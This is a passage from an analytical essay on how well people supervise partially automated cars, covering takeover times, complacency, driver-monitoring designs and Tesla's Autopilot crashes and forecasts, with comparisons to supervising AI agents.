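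In 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian, whom a Cruise taxi then dragged, and Cruise took its fleet off the streets. The company resumed in some markets in May 2024 with human safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding the service that December, so the interim ended because the product was withdrawn, as has happened with some Level 3 cars.

These reversals matter for the break-even calculation. A developer that counts only the months until the first driverless ride will underestimate T, because the system may need a supervisor again later. By then, the developer may have let its trained operators go or scrapped the equipment they used.

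### The planning fallacy

Developers could miss their predicted dates without intending to mislead. In 1979 the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis to predict when they would submit it. The students also predicted when they would submit it if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

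| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

On average, students took 64% longer to finish their theses than their best guess, and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

In later experiments in the same paper, people who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans for the task and rarely about how earlier tasks had gone. Asking them to recall earlier tasks did not help by itself. The bias disappeared only when they also had to connect that experience to the current task. This suggests that a developer that follows Akerlof's remedy and prints its old forecasts beside each new one also needs to make managers explain why the new forecast should be more accurate than the last.

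A thesis is a much smaller project than a driverless car, and the students, unlike Tesla, had little to gain from giving an early date. Hetzner names the promise of autonomy as one of the main reasons investors valued Tesla at $1.3 trillion. The experiment makes it plausible that developers believe their own dates, but it doesn't show that any particular developer did.

Fast progress can also mislead engineers into thinking that full autonomy is near when it is still years away. In January 2025 Musk praised crowd-sourced figures in which the latest Tesla software drove 724 highway miles between critical interventions by the driver, up from 85 for versions no more than six months older. In cities, the figure had risen only from 21 miles to 40. Waymo's cars had averaged 17,311 miles between interventions in 2023. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but taken at face value, Tesla's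 city figure would have to double nearly nine times to match Waymo's. At one doubling every six months, that would take more than four years, until about the middle of 2029.

As it turned out, this extrapolation was itself too pessimistic about Austin, where the safety monitors seem to have been gone by August 2026.

### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Forecasters have often underestimated AI by a lot. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed a tournament it had run in 2022. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google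 DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This is a serious problem for applying the lesson of driverless cars to AI agents. A manager at an AI company who lengthened every internal forecast to allow for the planning fallacy would have been wrong about mathematics, and probably about programming. If agents improve faster than even their developers expect, the interim might be shorter than planned, and premise 3 would be false for agents.

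But the olympiad forecast was about when a system would be able to do a task. The interim lasts until a person can safely leave the system alone with it, which may be much later. A system that solves a hard problem on half its attempts has shown that it can do it, but anyone who uses its answers still has to check every one.

Figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show the gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it does fairly dependably. METR times software tasks by how long skilled people need for them, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. In December 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time, then the record, but only 27-minute tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far behind at 50%, with 2 hours 42 minutes, but slightly ahead at 80%, with 32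 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but even 80% would be a poor standard for leaving an agent alone with a customer database, since it means one failure in five.

Code written by AI agents can pass automated tests and still need human review. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers of open-source projects review agent-written code that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so this share is weak evidence of what today's agents can do. It does show that agents can score well on a benchmark well before their work stops needing review.

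The time between when a system can do a task and when it is allowed to do it unsupervised depends on how much harm an error could do. For an agent that only suggests wording, there may be almost no gap. On the freeway, the gap is years. Waymo's cars could drive there long before the company let them carry the public without a specialist at the wheel, and they now have specialists at the wheel again.

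Rapid progress also creates new interim periods. Each gain in ability lets a developer give its system tasks it could not attempt before, at first with a person supervising. An AI company could be right that its agents will soon do this year's tasks unsupervised and still have as many supervisors next year for harder tasks.

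## How well people supervise automation without support

A long interim causes harm only if supervisors miss errors that better equipment would have helped them catch, which is premise 4. Crash investigations can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates the many errors that a driver noticed and corrected. Experiments and recordings of ordinary driving are more useful because they can include successes as well as failures.

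### Why rare failures are hard to catch

When a self-driving car rarely makes errors, its driver gets almost no feedback that looking away is dangerous. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its driver spends a tenth of the time looking at a phone. On average, the driver will cover 100,000 miles before an error happens during a look at the phone. For most people, that is years of looking away without harm. If the car made an error every 50 miles, the driver would be caught looking away within about 500 miles and would probably put the phone away.

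Watching a reliable system also takes attention away from other tasks. In a classic experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers operate a simple computer flight simulator in 30-minute sessions. The volunteers kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system looked for engine faults and fixed them. The volunteers had to catch any faults the system missed. For some volunteers, the system found either 87.5% or 56.25% of faults throughout, while for others it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

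Volunteers caught 82% of the faults that the automated system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability stayed the same. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching for faults was their only task, they caught them very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

The participants could monitor the system, at least for half an hour, which is more hopeful than Bainbridge's view that monitoring is close to impossible. They monitored it poorly when they had other work and the automation behaved predictably. The experiment is only indirect evidence about rare failures, because it compared steady with changing reliability, and even the better system missed a fault about every five minutes. A driver whose car makes a dangerous error once a year has much less reason to keep checking.

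Trust seems to have a similar effect in cars. In a driving simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

### How long a takeover takes

A driver who notices a problem or hears an alert still needs time to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people take back control of a car from automation, mostly Level 3. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One large analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 280 feet in that time.

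Average times in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, and within studies a minority of drivers typically take far longer than the rest. A designer who plans for the average driver leaves that minority without enough time. Researchers have often tested a seven-second warning, but some found it too short, and recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Much longer warnings can be counterproductive because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

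Results from simulators may not carry over to the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. The times may have been short because the drivers were testers who expected to intervene.

These figures apply when the car asks the driver to take over. A Level 2 car may give no warning, as with the stopped truck, so the driver also has to notice the danger unaided. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on real roads. They examined 6,206 in detail, leaving out those in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light.

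In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of the cases, the time left before a collision at current speeds dropped lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved five seconds after the takeover. A driver may therefore notice a hazard in time to touch the brake but too late to respond safely.

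Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was plainly visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. These drivers intervened in a situation something like the one with the truck. However, the collection contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers failed to intervene.

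### How attention changes over weeks of use

Most experiments last an hour or less, whereas drivers may take weeks to get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by car insurers, has worked with MIT to record drivers over longer periods. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo for four weeks. The car had a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. They used video to measure the share of time drivers spent doing something distracting with their hands and eyes, such as holding a phone, using the car's screen or eating.

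Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent distracted.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
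| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in the first two groups were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction with the system then more than tripled. Drivers in the last group were, from the start, distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist.

The software or the training might explain the difference between the groups. Researchers emphasized the system's limits to the first 20 drivers and its benefits to the last nine. The last group also drove more than twice as much as either of the others.

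The evidence for an increase over time comes from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, the first group used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour and the second for about 36 minutes. Only the second group's increase in overall distraction was statistically significant. The last group's figures are more reliable because they come from almost 26 hours with the system. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan said that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. That result comes from an earlier analysis of the first group, so it doesn't independently confirm the increase.

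The drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they did so mainly in light traffic, looking at a phone may have been less dangerous than at other times. The study measured distraction, so it can't show how many hazards the distracted drivers would have missed.

### The study that found vigilant drivers

Other research from MIT found that drivers handled hazards well. Fridman and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, studied people who used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, for 34.8% of their miles. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and picked out the "tricky situations," in which something ahead required a response. They judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or reacted to it in time.

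*MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the news site Slashdot, reports 8,682 tricky situations in 323,384 miles of driving. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of them and reacted promptly in another 4.5%. The researchers put the remaining 4.9% in an "other" category and found no slow or missed responses. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance," meaning they paid enough attention to handle the situations that arose.

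The main weakness is that Fridman and colleagues, as they acknowledged, examined only hazards that led the driver to switch Autopilot off. A driver who doesn't notice a hazard has no reason to do that, so the worst lapses would tend to be missing from the data. Wang and Zhou's collection has the same gap. Fridman and colleagues also said that their results might not apply to other drivers or versions of Autopilot, and that they had too little data to estimate the risk of a crash.

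Even without that gap, a perfect record over the roughly 112,500 miles the drivers covered on Autopilot would not rule out a serious problem. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would be compatible with a true rate as high as one miss every 37,500 miles. With hundreds of thousands of cars on the road, that rate would mean many misses every day.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* criticized the research for avoiding the human-factors problems central to the dispute. That criticism seems too dismissive. The study is good evidence that drivers who take over usually do so in time, and it is compatible with the Volvo results if people tend to look away when the road seems safe. They would then handle ordinary hazards they can see coming but miss the occasional unexpected one. Fridman and colleagues said that their findings did not rule out large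 benefits from driver monitoring.

### Whether drivers obey alerts or learn to satisfy them

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on attention alerts. The researchers recorded 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot monitored drivers with a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel, not with the cabin camera. If the sensor detected nothing for a while, the screen showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the car beeped, then slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

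| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent first alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the beeping started, but also how much they could do before the first alert appeared. In the seconds around these alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display was 9 points higher. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

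The alerts therefore seem to have replaced a few long lapses with many short ones. Mueller and colleagues regard this as a partial success, since the risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away. But every driver received alerts, so the study cannot show how inattentive they would have been without them.

Part of the problem was that the sensor measured force on the wheel, which is only loosely related to attention. In about half of the cases with usable video, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when the first alert appeared but weren't applying enough force for the sensor to detect. On 126 occasions, drivers stopped the alert with a knee or another part of the body. Moving the wheel stopped the alert whether or not they were looking at the road. An AI agent's approval prompt has the same weakness if the user clicks without reading.

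Lockouts penalize the driver, and their number fell over the month. But one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall may mostly reflect that driver's learning. Three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout, in one case within two seconds.

### Cameras, and what they miss

A camera aimed at the driver's face provides better information about attention than a steering sensor. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), from the American motoring association AAA, calls camera systems "direct" monitoring and the others "indirect." But a camera system still needs rules for deciding when the driver is inattentive, and poor rules can remove much of its advantage.

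The camera system in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E normally alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five seconds. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), glances at the road of 0.4 seconds or less reset the timer. A driver could in principle look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.4 and keep repeating this, spending 92% of the time looking elsewhere without an alert. When the NTSB had a person look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system consistently recorded that the person was looking through the windshield.

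Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, already has better rules. It expects an alert after a driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any half-minute. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Under these rules, the driver in the example would get an alert almost immediately.

IIHS began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in 2024. Teslarati reported that of the first 14 systems, IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Mueller said many systems do not adequately check whether the driver is watching the road, and many alerts come too late or are too weak. IIHS rated the Mach-E poor overall, but rated its driver monitoring acceptable and its attention reminders good. A system can do well in these categories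 and still have the flaws the NTSB found.

A driver can look straight at a hazard and fail to act, so even a perfect eye tracker could not detect every lapse. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and researchers had told some of them explicitly about the system's limits. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Still, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

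These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with it. Some may also have assumed that researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous, so the 28% crash rate could overstate the risk on ordinary roads. But the result shows that a safeguard can keep drivers' eyes on the road and still not prevent crashes. A follow-up with 54 of the participants, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), found patterns earlier in the drive that distinguished drivers likely to crash. A more sophisticated monitor might be able to use such patterns to intervene sooner.

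### Which designs help, and by how much

Nobody has yet shown how many crashes driver monitoring prevents in Level 2 cars. Researchers have mostly measured behavior that probably affects crashes. NHTSA (2026) found that alerts that escalate in stages can help drowsy drivers stay in their lane, at least for a short time. In June 2026, NHTSA also announced a 48-participant study to test whether monitoring works when it accounts for the traffic and the driver's physical state.

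Cars can also keep drivers involved by letting them share the steering. Some Level 2 cars switch off steering assistance when the driver turns the wheel slightly, while others keep it on and let the driver make small corrections. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in certain situations. The difference is large, but it reflects what people said they would do, and more careful drivers may have bought those cars.

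Drivers do not always turn off a monitor that annoys them. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a monitoring camera. Some thought certain alerts were false alarms, yet 87% kept the system on for most or all of their trips.

Fortune (2024) reported that BMW's tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the driver-monitoring camera for a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. BMW did use a camera for its hands-free system. If those tests were sound, BMW left the camera off in the hands-on system because it doubted the benefit, not out of neglect.

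### Whether to spend the money on the machine instead

If people supervise badly even with support, a developer might do better to spend the money on improving the car. Google drew a similar conclusion after watching its employees commute in its test cars in 2012. There is good evidence for one version of this argument, which is that a developer with money for only one safeguard should probably choose emergency braking over a monitoring camera. IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without them. It found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

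But emergency braking is also an interim safeguard, so this is an argument about which safeguards to build first. It also doesn't cover some dangerous situations. The NTSB concluded that the Mach-E's collision avoidance system probably could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. The driver may be the only protection left in those cases.

Suppose emergency braking halves the rate of harm in the earlier break-even example, from 0.1 to 0.05 a month. If monitoring still prevents 60% of the remaining harm, it saves $0.4 million a month after running costs and pays for itself in 30 months instead of 12, so it is still worth building for a 60-month interim. If it prevents only 30%, it takes 120 months to pay for itself, and the developer should spend the money elsewhere. The objection therefore depends on the share of harm that monitoring prevents, which researchers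 have not measured.

By contrast, spending on full autonomy may not help today's supervisors before the developer can remove them. Smaller improvements along the way can reduce errors, but supervisors can become complacent enough to cancel the benefit, as in the earlier break-even example.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* recommends that designers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that they must take an active part. Shared steering is one attempt at the latter. It makes the car feel less autonomous, so a company trying to sell autonomy may find it hard to choose.

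## Tesla's driver monitoring and its forecasts of autonomy

Tesla provides the most direct evidence for the first two premises, that a developer expects full autonomy soon and therefore invests less in interim safeguards. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has publicly explained why he thought driver monitoring would soon stop mattering. He also reportedly helped choose the type of driver monitoring in Tesla's cars.

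### The 2019 interview

In *Elon Musk*, an April 2019 podcast interview, Fridman asked Musk whether Tesla's self-driving software would need human supervision for some time. Fridman had led the MIT study that found Autopilot drivers to be vigilant, and Tesla offered him the interview after the study came out. Musk replied that the cars would have to detect hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so. After that, he thought, Tesla would have to prove to regulators, with enough data, that the car was perhaps 200% or 300% safer than a person and that having someone watch it made no real difference.

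Fridman then asked whether drivers in general would stay as vigilant as those in the study. Musk said the system was improving so fast that the question would very soon be moot. He expected human intervention to start making the car less safe, possibly by the end of 2019, and said he would be shocked if that had not happened by the end of 2020. He compared drivers to elevator operators, saying that now that elevators stop at each floor automatically, a person working a lever would only add danger.

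Musk said that driver monitoring makes sense for a system that is no more reliable than a human, but does not help much once the system is far better. This is reasonable, since a system that makes almost no dangerous errors leaves little for an attentive driver to prevent. But Autopilot was not clearly that reliable in April 2019. Drivers in Fridman's study switched it off in a tricky situation about once every 13 miles of use. Autopilot might have handled many of those situations by itself, but that rate gave little reason to think it was more reliable than its drivers.

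By Musk's own test, monitoring probably made sense at the time, and his case against it depended on the forecast of autonomy. Fridman disagreed with him, saying in his introduction to the interview that well-designed camera monitoring would probably help in both the short and the long term.

Musk's 2019 interview with Fridman is good evidence that he publicly expected a short period before full autonomy, and that he drew the conclusion described in premise 2. It is weaker evidence of what he privately believed, because he also had a commercial reason to make the forecast. He told Fridman that a Tesla was an appreciating asset because software would make it autonomous. The interview also can't establish why Tesla had chosen its monitoring system several years earlier.

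### The engineers' proposals

Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*, quoting a May 2018 Wall Street Journal report, says that Tesla engineers repeatedly discussed sensors to check that drivers were watching the road or holding the wheel, both before and after Autopilot's introduction in 2015. Executives including Musk rejected the ideas because of the cost, and because they worried that the sensors would not work or would annoy drivers by beeping too often. Engadget's *Tesla reportedly nixed Autopilot safeguards for cost and ineffectiveness* (2018) also mentions doubts about how well eye tracking would work for drivers of different heights.

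One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said, "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it." The first half of the quote supports the incentive explanation, as does the sources' account of pressure to reach a certain profit margin on each car. The second half is ambiguous. Musk may have been confident that the cars would soon drive themselves, which would support the expectation explanation. Or he may have thought that drivers would supervise well enough without eye tracking, however long they had to do so.

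Musk replied on Twitter that the report was false, and that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, not because of its cost. He cited no trials. Earlier that month, he had told analysts on a call that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent. His position in 2018 therefore seems to have been that drivers did stop paying attention but that eye tracking would not fix the problem.

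The cost of hardware cannot fully explain Tesla's decision not to add eye-tracking to Autopilot. Electrek's *Tesla chose not to add eye-tracking to Autopilot because it’s ineffective* pointed out that the Model 3 already had a camera facing the driver, which Tesla had not activated. Tesla would mainly have needed to write software for it, though that might still have been difficult. An ordinary cabin camera might have worked badly at night, whereas Cadillac's Super Cruise, a rival system, used infrared light to track the driver's head. Tesla's code for the camera referred both to Autopilot and to the Tesla Network, its planned ride-hailing service, so the engineers may have installed the camera partly for a time when nobody would be driving.

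### What a steering-wheel sensor measures

Tesla relied on a sensor that measured twisting force on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands was enough to register, according to the NTSB report on a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida. If the sensor detected nothing for a set time, the car began escalating warnings like those in the month-long Model 3 study. Any detectable force on the wheel cancelled the warnings and restarted the timer.

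The table shows how long a driver could go without touching the wheel before the first warning, on a fairly straight highway of a kind Tesla considered suitable.

| Autopilot software | Above 45 mph | In slower traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7.1, in the Williston car (May 2016) | 1 to 5 minutes | No warning |
| Version 8 (from September 2016) | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle | 10 minutes at 8 to 45 mph |
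| Version in a car that crashed in Culver City (January 2018) | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle | 10 minutes at 8 to 25 mph |

A car at 70 mph travels three and a half miles in three minutes. European rules due to take effect in 2018 required lane-keeping systems to give a first warning after 15 seconds, or about 0.3 miles at that speed. Tesla also allowed drivers more time when they were following another vehicle. The extra time is understandable if the car follows traffic well, but the vehicle ahead can hide a stopped one until it changes lanes.

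The sensor's main weakness is that it measures what drivers do with their hands, not where they are looking, and shorter intervals would not have fixed this. The NTSB concluded that steering wheel torque is a poor substitute for measuring attention because driving is mainly a visual task.

In 2017, the NTSB listed cars from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that, like Tesla's, monitored their drivers through steering torque. Toyota had put eye tracking in its Lexus cars, and Cadillac was about to sell a system that tracked the driver's head.

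### Three crashes on Autopilot

In the Williston crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was not designed to recognize crossing traffic. In 37 minutes of driving with the system on, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough time to prevent the crash. It blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver go so long without paying attention.

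Investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive, so nobody knows whether a camera would have detected it. A limit on where Autopilot could run might have been more useful in this case. Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on controlled-access highways. This road was not one, but the software did not prevent the driver from turning Autosteer on.

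NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes a crash in Culver City, California, that closely resembles the example of the stopped truck. A Tesla was following a larger vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle changed lanes, revealing a parked fire truck. With nothing moving ahead of it, the Tesla sped up toward the 80 mph its driver had set and hit the truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The sensor had detected no hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, but in such slow traffic the system would not have warned the driver until ten minutes had passed.

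The driver said he had been touching the wheel with his hand resting on his knee, while a witness thought he was looking down at a phone. The crash came three or four seconds after the lane change. In the research on takeover times, drivers who received an alert took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, so even an attentive driver might have hit the truck, though probably at a lower speed. NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck* includes Autopilot's design in the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention and misuse of the system.

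The crash that eye tracking would have been most likely to prevent happened in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Autopilot steered a Tesla into the paved area between a highway and an exit lane, where it hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* concludes that a phone game had probably distracted him, and that the car's ineffective monitoring had contributed to his inattention. According to Tesla, his hands had been off the wheel for only six seconds, so even a car following the European 15-second rule would not have warned him. A camera that followed Euro NCAP's three-second rule could have alerted him if he was looking at the phone.

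### Recommendations without a reply

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for, and to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. The NTSB can only recommend such changes. Transport Topics' *Tesla to Face Fresh Autopilot Scrutiny After Company Snubs NTSB* reported, ahead of a hearing in February 2020, that Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had explained how their systems kept drivers engaged, and that the NTSB found their answers acceptable. Tesla had not formally corresponded with the officials who track recommendations, although most recipients reply within 90 days. Krisher's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reported that Tesla had still not responded after four years.

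Tesla changed its monitoring after the Williston crash. The September 2016 update shortened some of the intervals and, after three warnings, locked drivers out of Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. By 2019, drivers in slow traffic got a warning after two minutes instead of ten. These changes cost little because they used the existing sensor. They are consistent with a developer taking inattention seriously but not wanting to invest in a new system, either because of the expense or because it expected not to need one for long.

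No US regulation required more driver monitoring than Tesla provided. NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, which followed the Williston crash, but said it had not ruled out a defect. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to assess whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, and to help develop a performance standard for driver monitoring that all new Level 2 cars would have to meet. NHTSA (2020) answered that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted, and that it would consider action on monitoring after further research.

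### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA later decided to investigate after all. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed investigation EA22002, covers about two million Teslas and 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of the crashes because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated, and divided the remaining 467 into three groups.

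| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The Tesla left the road where tires had little grip, such as on a wet surface | 145 |

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was not appropriate for a system as permissive as Autopilot. Autopilot was easier to switch on than other carmakers' systems and took more control of the car, which encouraged drivers to trust it more than its abilities justified. In NHTSA's view, this mismatch led to avoidable crashes.

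The 211 frontal crashes are the best evidence for premise 4 in Tesla's case, because they bear directly on whether a person could have intervened. However, they show only what an attentive driver could have done, and a better monitor would not have made every driver attentive. If it had restored attention in time in 60% of these crashes, it would have helped in about 127 of them, compared with about 42 at 20%. Nobody has measured the actual percentage, but a test-track experiment in which 28% of drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle suggests that it is well below 100%.

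Preventing the crashes in the other two groups would partly require different safeguards. Drivers who turn Autosteer off without noticing need an unmistakable signal that they are now steering, and the software needs to limit the system's use on slippery roads, where Tesla advises against using it. NHTSA did not relate its crash counts to miles driven, so its figures do not show whether Teslas crashed more often than similar cars.

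### The recall and the cabin camera

On December 12, 2023, after several conversations with NHTSA about these findings, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether Autosteer was on. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked.

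By the time of the recall, Tesla was also using the cabin camera. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), first posted in December 2023, says the company monitors drivers through both steering torque and a camera. So sometime after May 2018, Tesla adopted a form of the technology that Musk had dismissed as ineffective. The company may have reversed its position because cameras and software had improved, which would be a good reason.

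Tesla says that both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) require attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel, but its check on drivers' hands now appears to be looser than this rule. Many owners say they can take their hands off for long periods, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Relaxing the check could be reasonable if the camera reliably detects where drivers are looking, because it would then provide better evidence of attention than the wheel sensor did.

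Some evidence suggests that the camera is not very reliable. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News report on 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when something obstructs the camera or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. Some of the videos may be staged, and 43 is a small number for a fleet of millions. But sleep should be among the easiest lapses for a camera to recognize, so even a few genuine cases would suggest that drivers can defeat the system or that it reacts too slowly.

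### Tesla's defense

Tesla defends Autopilot's safety mainly by citing its crash rates. In the last quarter of 2022, it recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.40 million miles driven without it. The average for all US cars in 2021 was one per 652,000 miles. The company has made similar claims for years. After the NTSB published its findings on Culver City, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that drivers who used Autopilot remained safer than those without assistance.

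These comparisons are weak evidence that Autopilot causes the difference, because drivers use it mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. An older claim from 2018 was even less informative. Tesla said people were 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident in a car equipped with Autopilot hardware, but that figure includes trips on which nobody turned the system on.

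Even if Autopilot makes driving safer, Tesla may not have provided enough monitoring, because the system could still allow crashes that a camera would have prevented at a reasonable cost. The figures also describe the car and its driver together, so they can't show that the car alone met Musk's condition of being far more reliable than a human.

Tesla's better argument is that withholding a safety system from the public would be morally indefensible. If strict monitoring annoyed drivers so much that they stopped using Autopilot, and Autopilot prevents crashes, the monitoring could do more harm than good. The executives who worried about too much beeping may have had this in mind. But most of the Subaru owners in the earlier survey kept their monitoring camera on, although some owners complained of false alarms.

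The company also emphasizes that drivers agree to supervise the car and remain responsible for it. Most owners probably understand this. The Culver City driver told investigators that the name "Autopilot" was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself, but he still crashed. Even if the driver is to blame for a crash, a designer who can foresee that some drivers will look away still has to decide what the car should do when they do.

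### A crash that monitoring might not have prevented

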